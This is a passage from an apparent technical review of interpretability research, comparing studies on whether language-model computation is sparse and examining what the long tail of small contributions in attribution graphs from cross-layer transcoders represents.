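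Repeating this with 15 thresholds gave traces ranging from very small to nearly complete. The error fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew. If a few edges accounted for most of the model's output, the error should have dropped sharply once the trace included them. In OLMo2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, traces with 30% of the edges recovered at most the top 20% of the probability mass.

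The top 20% of the mass is the most likely tokens, taken in order until their probabilities add up to 20%. In the example with the cup, "tea" alone covers it. So a trace containing nearly a third of the graph could do little more than get the most likely token right.

To compare inputs, Kervadec and colleagues define computation density as the area under the curve of error against size:

ρ = ∫₀¹ ε(s) ds

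where ε(s) is the error of a trace with a share s of the edges. If the error fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, ρ would be 0.5, and if a tiny trace were already perfect, ρ would be close to 0. Most inputs were in the middle of the range, with wide variation. One sentence about a music critic had a density of 0.5, and one about the history of mathematics in social analysis had 0.8. The researchers concluded that their results call into question the assumption of sparsity behind much circuit research.

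### May 2026: computation looks sparse

In May, Kervadec and colleagues repeated the exercise. They still used L1 norms, but divided each edge's norm by the total for all edges entering the same node. They also replaced the threshold with a best-first search, which starts at the final state and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that connects to the trace, until the trace has a fixed number of edges.

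| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Text | 5,000 Wikipedia fragments of about 20 words | 5,000 Wikipedia sequences of about 40 words |
| Score of an edge | norm of the vector it carries | that norm as a share of all norms entering the same node |
| Search | keep all connected edges above one threshold | add the best available edge until the budget runs out |
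| Sizes | 15 thresholds | 26 budgets, from 0.001% to 80% of edges |
| Edges outside the trace | set to zero | set to zero |
| Error | total variation distance | total variation distance |
| Result | error falls roughly linearly | error falls steeply up to 1% of edges, then slowly |

This time, about 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token, and 1% recovered the top 40% to 60% of the probability mass. This is close to what is needed to generate good text, since a common method samples only from the top 60% of the mass.

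Getting from there to more than 60% of the mass took about ten times as many edges. Over most of the range, each equal increase in recovered probability multiplied the size of the trace by a roughly constant factor. If, for example, every further ten percentage points doubled the size, a trace that recovered 50% of the mass with 1% of the edges would need 16% of them to recover 90%. The researchers take this as a sign that many fairly independent paths each add a little to the rest of the distribution. That agrees with the view that computation is spread over many weak components, at least for the less likely tokens. So which camp the May results support depends on how much of the distribution a circuit has to reproduce.

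A computation can use a small share of the network and still be far too large to understand edge by edge. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 1% of the graph for a 100-token text is about 50,000 edges, which nobody could inspect by hand. Even 0.1% is about 5,000 edges.

Kervadec and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a circuit needs at least 0.1% of all edges to be basically faithful. But the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so 0.1% is about 800 edges for a 40-token text and 5,000 for a 100-token text. This makes a fixed percentage an odd choice for a minimum circuit size.

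The early part of the curve may also reflect the search as much as the model. The error began to fall steeply at around 0.01% to 0.02% of the edges, which is 80 to 160 edges for 40 tokens. In a model with 32 layers, the residual stream at the last token has 64 edges between the input and the output, two per layer. The search starts at the output, so a trace with fewer edges can hardly reach the input, and it can't carry any information about the text until it does. This would explain why the smallest traces consisted almost entirely of edges in the final layers. This explanation is an inference from the edge counts, whereas the paper describes this stage as the assembly of a core.

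### What could explain the reversal

The choice of models does not explain the difference, because both studies included Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B, the model for which 30% of the edges had recovered so little. The error measure and the type of ablation do not explain it either, because they were the same in both studies.

The longer texts probably explain some of the difference, but not all of it. One reason to expect an effect is that a longer text has a larger graph, so the same number of edges is a smaller share of it. If each word is one token, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 211,000 edges for 20 words and 818,000 for 40. The January traces with 30% of the edges would then have contained about 63,000 edges, and the May traces with 1% about 8,000. The May traces recovered more of the distribution with roughly an eighth as many edges, so the larger graph can't account for the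 difference.

Longer texts may also be easier to process. In an additional experiment in January, Kervadec and colleagues found that density fell as the context grew in three of five models, while the pattern was flatter in the other two. Twenty more words seem unlikely to turn a straight line into a curve that drops most of the way within the first 1% of edges, but neither paper runs the same search on both lengths to test this.

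That leaves how the methods score edges and how they search as the most likely causes. Neither paper compares the January method directly with the May method. The May paper tests four other scores, including one based on a different norm and one based on the angle between vectors, but not the January score. The following explanation is therefore also an inference.

A single threshold for the whole network tends to keep more edges where the vectors are large. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, since every layer adds to it. Suppose an early MLP writes a vector with a norm of 2 into a node where the only other incoming edge has a norm of 8, and a late head writes a vector with a norm of 5 into a node where all incoming norms add up to 500. With a threshold of 3, the search would keep the late head and drop the early MLP, even though the MLP supplies 20% of what enters its node and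 the head only 1%. If the search instead divides each edge's norm by the total at its node, it chooses the MLP first.

Dividing by the total also favours edges into nodes that have few incoming edges. At the 40th token, 1,281 edges enter the node after an attention layer with 32 heads: one from each head for each of the 40 tokens, plus one from the residual stream. Only two enter the node after an MLP. The May traces fit this account. Attention edges make up more than 99% of the full graph, but only about half of a trace that keeps 0.1% of the edges. About 30% of the trace's edges are residual edges and 20% are MLP edges. Four fifths of the trace's edges are in the first half of the network, where a fixed threshold is most likely to discard them.

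### Why a search gives only an upper bound

As with circuits for single tasks, the size of the trace a search finds is only an upper limit on how many edges the model needs. If a search finds no trace with 1% of the edges that reproduces the output well, one may still exist. Nobody can check every trace of that size, because even in GPT-2 small, the number of ways to choose 1% of the edges has nearly 800 digits.

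The two results are therefore compatible. The January search gave a loose upper bound on how many edges the models need, and the May search gave a much tighter one. We can't conclude from the January data that the computation itself is dense, because that would require a lower bound, and a failed search can't provide one. In May, Kervadec and colleagues likewise describe their own method as giving an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful subgraph.

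Their ablation may loosen the bound further. Zeroing 99% of the edges can give later layers unusual inputs, which would make a good trace look bad. For attention, they tried a milder version that removes edges before the model normalises its attention weights, so the remaining weights grow to compensate. The results were consistent with the main ones. They did not try mean ablation, which they consider technically difficult with edges this fine-grained.

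There is direct evidence that the choice of search can make a sparse computation look dense. Mueller and colleagues tested several methods on the same tasks, measuring how closely circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the edges matched the model. Like the density papers, they summarise the result as an area, the circuit-model distance:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges. A score of 0 is best. The measure avoids picking a cut-off, and it penalises a circuit that outscores the model as well as one that falls short.

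One of the methods was information flow routes, from which both density papers developed their searches. It keeps an edge if the vector it carries is similar to the vector at its destination, and it never tests what happens when an edge changes. These are the distances for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Search | Name task | Arithmetic | Easy science questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
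| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Edge attribution patching, averaged over several steps | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On the name task, information flow routes did worse than picking edges at random. Someone using only this method would conclude that choosing the right name takes most of the network. With attribution patching, the average deviation across all circuit sizes was only 0.01, so any serious mismatch must have been limited to circuits with a few per cent of the edges.

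The comparison only partly applies to the density papers, because they used the norm instead of similarity, and the norm worked better in their tests. Attribution patching would also have been hard to use in these papers, because it needs a corrupted prompt for every input, and ordinary text has no natural equivalent of changing the name in a sentence. But the table shows that a high area under the curve from this kind of search is weak evidence of dense computation. So the higher scores for science questions may mean that the model uses more of its edges for them, or that the search is worse at finding the right ones.

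### Uncertain predictions and rare words

Both density papers found that some inputs need larger traces than others, and that these tend to be the same inputs across models. The average correlation between two models' densities was 0.48 in the January paper and 0.52 in the May paper.

Traces tended to be larger when the model was less certain of the next token, as measured by the entropy of its prediction. The correlations were positive in every model but small, between 0.06 and 0.28 in January and between 0.04 and 0.37 in May. At the May average of 0.22, uncertainty would account for only about 5% of the variation in density.

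Part of this link may come from the error measure. If a model gives "Angeles" a probability of 98% after "Los", any trace that gives "Angeles" at least 95% has an error of at most 0.05, however it distributes the remaining probability. If the model spreads its prediction over fifty words, the trace has to get many of their probabilities roughly right to reach the same error. An uncertain prediction could therefore need a larger trace because there is more to reproduce, even if the model uses no more computation to produce it.

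Traces were also denser for rarer words. Kervadec and colleagues found this in January by letting the models continue 660 short prompts by 30 tokens each and using a regression to separate the effect of a word's frequency from that of its position. In May, the correlation between density and the frequency of the most likely token was between −0.45 and −0.22, somewhat stronger than the correlation between density and uncertainty. Both relationships held under the change in search method that reversed the main conclusion, so they are more trustworthy than either estimate of overall density.

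They also make the figure of 0.1% less impressive. If the most likely token is a common one such as "the", a trace could recover it from little more than general word frequencies. Kervadec and colleagues likewise suggest that small traces encode shallow statistics, while more complex dependencies need larger ones. The makeup of the small traces supports this. At 0.1% of the edges, the traces for two randomly chosen inputs shared about half of their combined components (a Jaccard overlap of 0.5), and in one model the most frequently used fifth of the components supplied 80% of the edges. Some of these common components must therefore do general work that has little to do with the particular text.

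This suggests that circuits found on narrow tasks are biased towards small sizes, because a model is likely to be certain when a prompt has a clear answer.

### Cut-offs in task studies

Studies of single tasks usually report one circuit, the smallest that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness. Wu and Barez looked for such circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using individual questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to law.

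The corrupted prompt keeps the four options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The score is the logit of the right option minus the average logit of the wrong ones. The circuit therefore has to account for how the question changes the model's preference among the options, but not for how the model recognises a multiple-choice format.

Because the usual faithfulness ratio is erratic on such questions, Wu and Barez replaced it with a bounded score:

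NDF = 1 − min( |(m(M) − m(C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))|, 1 )

The model M, the circuit C and the score m are the same as in the usual ratio, and m(∅) is the model's score on the corrupted prompt. The two measures agree when the circuit's score is between m(∅) and the full model's score, but they differ when the circuit overshoots the full model. For example, if m(∅) is 0.5 and the full model scores 4.0, a circuit that scores 4.7 gets 0.8 on this measure and 1.2 on the ratio. The circuit with a ratio of 2.15 gets 0 on this measure.

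When Wu and Barez ranked edges by attribution on the question alone, they needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7% of the graph, to reach an average faithfulness of about 0.6. They then had another language model write nine paraphrases of each question, built one circuit from each version, and kept the circuit that scored best on the original question. These circuits reached the same faithfulness with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the graph. The model and questions were the same, so a better search alone made the circuits 40 times smaller.

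Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score that is then reported inflates that score. To measure this effect on the astronomy questions, Wu and Barez also took the best of ten random circuits. These stayed near 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges, so the selection explains only a small part of the 0.6. But random circuits scored 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU even without selection, so 0.6 is not as far above chance as it looks.

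The method did less well on a larger model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 edges (0.3% of the graph) scored only 0.4 on average. Attribution on the question alone scored below that even with 300,000 edges. Wu and Barez conclude that the simpler search gives a false impression of dense computation. That is a fair reading of the comparison, but a score of 0.4 leaves most of the model's preference unexplained, and their result doesn't show how many more edges would explain the rest.

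An average can also hide very different cases. An average score of 0.6 could mean that every circuit recovers 60% of the preference, or that 60% of the circuits recover all of it and the rest recover none. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that average faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs.

A higher cut-off gave much larger circuits in a study of models that take both speech and text. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) investigated why such models tend to favour a written transcript over a recording that contradicts it. They first looked for the circuits that process each kind of input on its own. A typical prompt states that closed stations appear in normal font, and the model must choose between "open" and "closed". The corrupted version states the opposite.

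Cho and colleagues ranked attention heads and MLP neurons by attribution, kept the top share, and gave all the others their values from the corrupted version. They chose the smallest size at which faithfulness exceeded 0.8, which was 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. They call these circuits relatively sparse, but these shares are at least ten times the 1% of edges that recovered about half of the probability mass in the May study.

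However, percentages of components and of edges measure different things, and the tests differ too. Cho and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components they selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that this is a weaker test than keeping only selected edges, because a component can use connections that the search never identified. Even under this weaker test, the audio models needed 10% to 20% of their components. If the researchers had accepted 0.6, as in the headline result for MMLU, they would have reported smaller circuits from the same data.

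At equal sizes, such as 10% of the model's components, speech circuits generally matched the model less closely than text circuits did. Cho and colleagues infer that the models spread speech processing over more components. The gap may also arise because the attribution method ranks components less accurately for speech. If so, a better search could narrow it, as it did for the exam questions.

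## What the long tail of small contributions in attribution graphs contains

An attribution graph assigns a weight to every contribution behind one output on one prompt, including the small ones that a circuit search would discard. Usually, a few contributions are large and a great many are small. This long tail could be noise, one concept divided among many features, several mechanisms working in parallel, or a sign of computation that the features miss. The few large nodes are a fair summary of a sparse computation if the tail is mostly noise, but if it is mostly real computation, any graph small enough to read omits part of how the model reached its answer.

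Anthropic published the method in March 2025, and several other groups have since replicated it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) develops it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024.

### From a prompt to a graph

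The method swaps the model's MLP layers for features from a transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ approximates that layer's MLP output. The matrix E_ℓ contains the directions that the features read, and D_{k→ℓ} contains the directions that features from layer k write into layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the gap between ŷ_ℓ and the real MLP output and penalizes active features.

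The replacement model is the original model with these imitations in place of its MLP layers. Its attention heads run as usual, and errors in one layer carry over into the next. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so trivial predictions did not inflate the figure.

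To study one prompt more exactly, researchers build a local replacement model. They measure the error in the features' reconstruction at each layer and token, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations. The output then matches the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for that prompt, because the errors differ from prompt to prompt. The match is not evidence that the features explain the output, since the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

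The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. A feature that is active at two tokens counts as two nodes. Freezing makes the features' effects on one another linear, so the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has a simple weight:

W(s→t) = a_s Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

The source's activation is a_s, the vector the source writes at layer ℓ is d_{s,ℓ}, and the direction the target reads is e_t. The matrix J_ℓ carries the vector to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. If the source's activation is 2.0 and the rest of the formula equals 0.3, the edge's weight is 0.6. The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its input.

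Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose *circuit-tracer* is an open-source version of the method, stress that these weights are exact once the nonlinear parts are frozen, whereas other gradient-based methods only estimate them. By default, their software traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability, so a graph covers more of the output than a comparison of two names does.

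### Influence and cancellation

An edge shows only a direct effect. To rank nodes by their total effect on the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. They call the resulting matrix A and add up the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The entry of B for a node and the output is the node's influence.

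An example graph has four nodes: a token, a feature, an error node and the logit of the answer. The feature adds 4 to the logit, the error node subtracts 4, and the token directly adds 2, so the logit is 2. The feature receives 3 from the token and 1 from the error node.

| Node | Direct contribution to the logit | Share of direct input (A) | Through the feature (A²) | Influence (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
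| Token | +2 | 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Feature | +4 | 0.4 | none | 0.4 |
| Error node | −4 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 0.5 |

The direct contributions of the feature and the error node cancel, so the logit would still be 2 without them. They still make up 80% of the direct input in A, because absolute values count both in full. This is reasonable for large contributions, since removing only one of the two would change the answer a lot, but it can be misleading for a long tail. If 100 nodes each contribute 0.1 with random signs, their absolute values add up to 10, while the size of their actual sum is typically about 1, so the tail's measured influence would be about ten times its net effect.

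Two scores measure how much of a graph the features account for. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at tokens instead of error nodes, which is 0.5 in the example. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. That share is 0.6 for the logit and 0.75 for the feature, so the score is (1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) / 1.4 = 0.64. The completeness score is more lenient because it counts all input from a feature, even if an error node activated that feature.

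Neither score measures what the features could do on their own, so a completeness score of 0.70 does not mean that the graph reproduces 70% of the behaviour.

### The size of the tail

In the 18-layer model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features are active at each token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average is 235 out of 30 million. A 20-token prompt would activate about 1,760 features in the 18-layer model and 4,700 in Haiku, so the graphs could have at most about 1.5 million and 11 million edges between features. The actual counts are lower because information flows only to later layers and never to earlier tokens, but Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can have millions of edges.

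An unpruned attribution graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of all influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. The removed nodes, roughly 90% of the total, therefore account for only about 20% of the influence. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

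Ameisen and colleagues applied four levels of pruning to the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The last column shows each increase in the completeness score divided by the number of added nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score | Gain per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 0.021 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.0043 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 |
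| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds 0.12 to the score, or 0.0043 per node. Going from 137 to 236 adds 0.04, or 0.0004 per node, about a tenth as much. Some decline is inevitable unless influence is spread evenly, because the pruning selects the most influential nodes first, but this decline is steep. For this prompt, a few dozen nodes account for most of the traceable input, but raising the score from 0.58 to 0.87 takes almost nine times as many nodes.

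The score counts pruned nodes as errors, so the missing 0.13 at the bottom of the table doesn't distinguish features that the researchers discarded from computation that the transcoder never captured.

### Noise and interference

Some small contributions probably have no function. Because of superposition, feature directions overlap, so nearly every feature has some connection to every later one. Ameisen and colleagues call the strength of such a connection through the residual stream a virtual weight. For a feature that promotes the names of games, they found that many of the strongest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games.

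These interference weights often have no effect, because the two features they connect are never active together. In a sample of 1,000 features, checked on about 150 million tokens, this was true of a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights. Ameisen and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since the features might be active together on other text.

An attribution graph already leaves out connections between features that are not active on the prompt. Interference can only enter it through features that happen to be active together and feed each other slightly because their directions overlap. To separate such connections from useful ones, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight V by a measure of how often the features are active together:

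V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target, and E is the average over many texts. The top connections of the game feature then made much more sense. But some connections with tiny virtual weights also rose to the top, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. The formula also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the formula gives a working connection a value of zero.

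The transcoder itself can add noise. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting point. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and these accounted for 14% of all activations. About half of the matched features were near copies of individual neurons. In a separate test, the features that matched no neuron contributed almost nothing to a correct account of how the layer responds to small changes in its input. Much of what appears in a graph may therefore depend on the training run.

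Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLP layers with only their most active neurons, followed by a trained linear correction. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the activations better. So some of what a transcoder reconstructs makes no difference to the output.

Such artefacts don't seem to explain the long tail, because they don't appear to be rarer among the most influential nodes. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, near copies of neurons made up 56% to 61% of the nodes whether the researchers kept 10 features per token or 100, so the mixture seems to stay about the same, at least in this range. Features without a matching neuron aren't all artefacts. For about three quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that responded to the phrase, while individual neurons almost never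 did.

### One concept in many features

Transcoders often divide a concept more finely than a researcher would, which is known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a graph from a larger transcoder can have more nodes for the same step of the computation.

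The researchers handle this by grouping related features into supernodes. In one prompt, the model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters here, and all three feed the same later nodes, so they form one supernode. Another supernode contains six features for producing a D. Grouping turns a graph of hundreds of nodes into a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes, much as the twenty writer heads reduce to a single direction.

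Features that repeat across layers also add nodes to the graph. The residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so a model may have to amplify information repeatedly to keep it detectable. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in the first layer, and the average path from the tokens to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

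Merging can also hide real steps. With ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version does not show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a toy model whose computation the researchers knew. The cross-layer transcoder turned a chain of steps into a sum of one-step contributions. In a forum version of the paper, the researchers add that common sparsity penalties can reward this rewriting, and that they have preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. A sum of many small, direct contributions may therefore represent a few steps in sequence.

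Features can also break up continuous structure. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers at several organisations replicated the method in 2025, and they note that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other work suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, but attribution graphs of addition contain many separate features, each for a particular combination of inputs.

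Splitting is the best-documented reason why a graph has more nodes than the computation has steps. But the examples come from influential features researchers chose to study, so they don't show how much of the tail could be grouped into supernodes. The grouping is also subjective. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) forms groups automatically and compares them with random feature sets with the same size and distribution over layers. This comparison helps check whether a group has a specific effect, which a plausible label can't establish.

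### Parallel mechanisms

A weak contribution can also belong to a separate mechanism that supports the same answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the sum, another narrows the estimate, and a third computes the last digit. Almost no features represent the full answer until the last layers.

Ameisen and colleagues checked this by reversing the features for the final 6 of 36. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to the one that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for the 9 of 59 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. Despite this mismatch, the experiments show that the model estimates the size of the sum and its last digit largely separately.

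Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination when Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another ran directly from Dallas to Austin. Keeping only the strongest path could therefore give a faithful but incomplete circuit.

When a model uses several parallel mechanisms for a behaviour, the behaviour can involve many more features than the graph for any one prompt shows. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent across the 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, although only about 88 features of any kind are active at a typical token. The group that replicated the method describes attribution graphs as execution traces, which show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. So a small graph for one prompt is weak evidence that the whole behaviour uses a small circuit.

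These studies show that models combine mechanisms, but the researchers found those mechanisms among the influential nodes that remained after pruning. Testing whether the weakest nodes also form mechanisms is harder, because changing one of them would barely affect the output.

### Computation that the features miss

An error node represents everything the transcoder missed at one layer and token. It contributes to other nodes but has no inputs, so any path traced back to it ends there. In the 18-layer model, 17 layers have an MLP, so a 20-token prompt has up to 340 error nodes. Each counts as one node, however many small contributions it contains. Part of the long tail may therefore be missing from the node counts.

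The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. How much this error affects a graph depends on the length of the graph's paths. For a prompt that ends in "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length could explain why the replacement scores differ so much more than the completeness scores. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features, a path of 2.3 steps, as with the cross-layer transcoder, avoids error nodes about 0.8^2.3 = 60% of the time. With 78% and 3.7 steps, as with ordinary transcoders, the figure is 40%. This is only a rough check, since the path lengths come from the Copenhagen prompt, but it suggests that graphs miss the most when a computation has many steps.

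*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders, reports better scores for newer ones, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These transcoders still leave 20% to 30% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Either much of the missing variance is irrelevant to the output, as Shabalin and Piotrowski's results would suggest, or the completeness score is too high. The replacement score isn't a reliable measure of how well transcoders reproduce the model's output either. When the replication group trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's predictions, the KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

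Features sometimes miss essential parts of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs that it studied in the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders, without correcting the errors. The pictures kept their composition and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Language models may lose fine distinctions in the same way, but this experiment can't show that they do.

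By default, graphs also omit inactive features, even those that are inactive because something suppressed them. In Haiku, features for known names suppress features that represent being unable to answer. This suppression helps explain why the model answers, but Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts with known and unknown names to find it.

A more direct test is to ablate features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. The graph is therefore a good guide to which features affect each other over short distances. Part of this agreement is automatic, because freezing attention almost guarantees the direct effects, so the experiments mainly test whether later effects also occur.

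Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the directions of the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew with every further layer. The sizes of the effects diverged much faster than their directions, and larger transcoders did worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling causes part of the mismatch. If so, that part comes from the approximation and not from missing features.

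Researchers often have to set features to a negative multiple of their normal value to change the model's answer, because setting them to zero has too little effect. If a supernode contained the whole mechanism, setting its features to zero should be enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture the mechanism only incompletely. The rest could be in split features that they left out of the supernode, in parallel paths, or in error nodes. The need for such strong interventions is the best reason to think that the tail isn't mostly noise, though it doesn't show where the rest of the mechanism is.

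### How much sparsity the method builds in

The figures of 88 and 235 active features are partly the researchers' choice. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for values in the low hundreds because early trials had given readable graphs in that range. For Haiku, they had to strengthen the penalty as the transcoder grew to keep the number of active features from rising. Some other transcoders fix the number in advance. The count therefore can't show how many concepts the model itself uses at a token.

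Ameisen and colleagues do not dispute this. They call sparsity key to the method's success and acknowledge that it relies on assuming that only active features matter. They argue that the result is still useful and can be tested. A penalty can make a transcoder use few features without ensuring that those features predict the model's output or the effects of interventions. Success on half of the test prompts is therefore evidence that a sparse description can capture much of the computation, though failure on the other half limits that conclusion just as much.

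The replication group's results offer some further support. For a graph of a given final size, the group got the best results by using transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as they wanted, then pruning. Pruning could remove most of the additional features without doing too much damage, so a milder sparsity penalty doesn't simply spread the influence evenly over them. Neurons are an even better comparison, because no sparsity penalty shaped them. Shabalin and Piotrowski's result with the most active neurons suggests that a layer's computation is fairly concentrated even without a dictionary. But they chose how many neurons to keep, and the model needed a trained correction to work well with only those neurons.

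Frozen attention is a more serious problem. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there, which is the interesting part. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B but not how it selected that option. Ameisen and colleagues admit that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless". They defend freezing attention as a way to first explain what the model does given where it attends, and then separately explain why it attends there.

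Freezing also makes the graph look simpler than it is. An edge between two features adds up every route through the attention heads, so a single edge can hide a long tail of weak heads acting together. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* counted the heads behind such edges. In one example, accounting for 80% of the attribution took more than forty heads in ordinary GPT-2 and five in a version trained to have sparse attention. Over ten graphs, reaching 90% took 3.4 times as many heads and 16.1 times as many pairs of attending and attended tokens in the ordinary model as in the sparse one.

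*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025), published four months after the original papers, began to explain the attention patterns too. A head's attention score is a product of the attending token's query and the other token's key. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. With 100 active features at each token, one head has 10,000 pairs for those two tokens. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and record which heads carry each edge. To limit the number of routes, they use features of the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear.

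In the example with Aunt Sally, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", the researchers had to remove the feature for such a name from the keys of between 3% and 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the other heads, which suggests that those heads otherwise compensate. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features marking a correct answer. But the researchers could not fully explain how the model determined which answer was correct, because part of the computation ran through error nodes.

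*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which a head compares queries and keys into interpretable components with few dimensions. A head gives a high attention score when the features of the query and the key line up within one of these components. If a few components were enough to describe most heads, a short list could replace thousands of feature pairs, and part of the long tail in attention would depend on the choice to use feature pairs as the unit.

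Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Even for those prompts, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their published examples are a biased sample, so they show that some computations have a core that researchers can trace and manipulate, but not how common this is. The failures on the other three quarters are not evidence that those computations are spread out, because a graph can also be unreadable when the crucial step is in an attention pattern or hidden by error nodes.

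## Whether the model uses the small circuits that pruning finds

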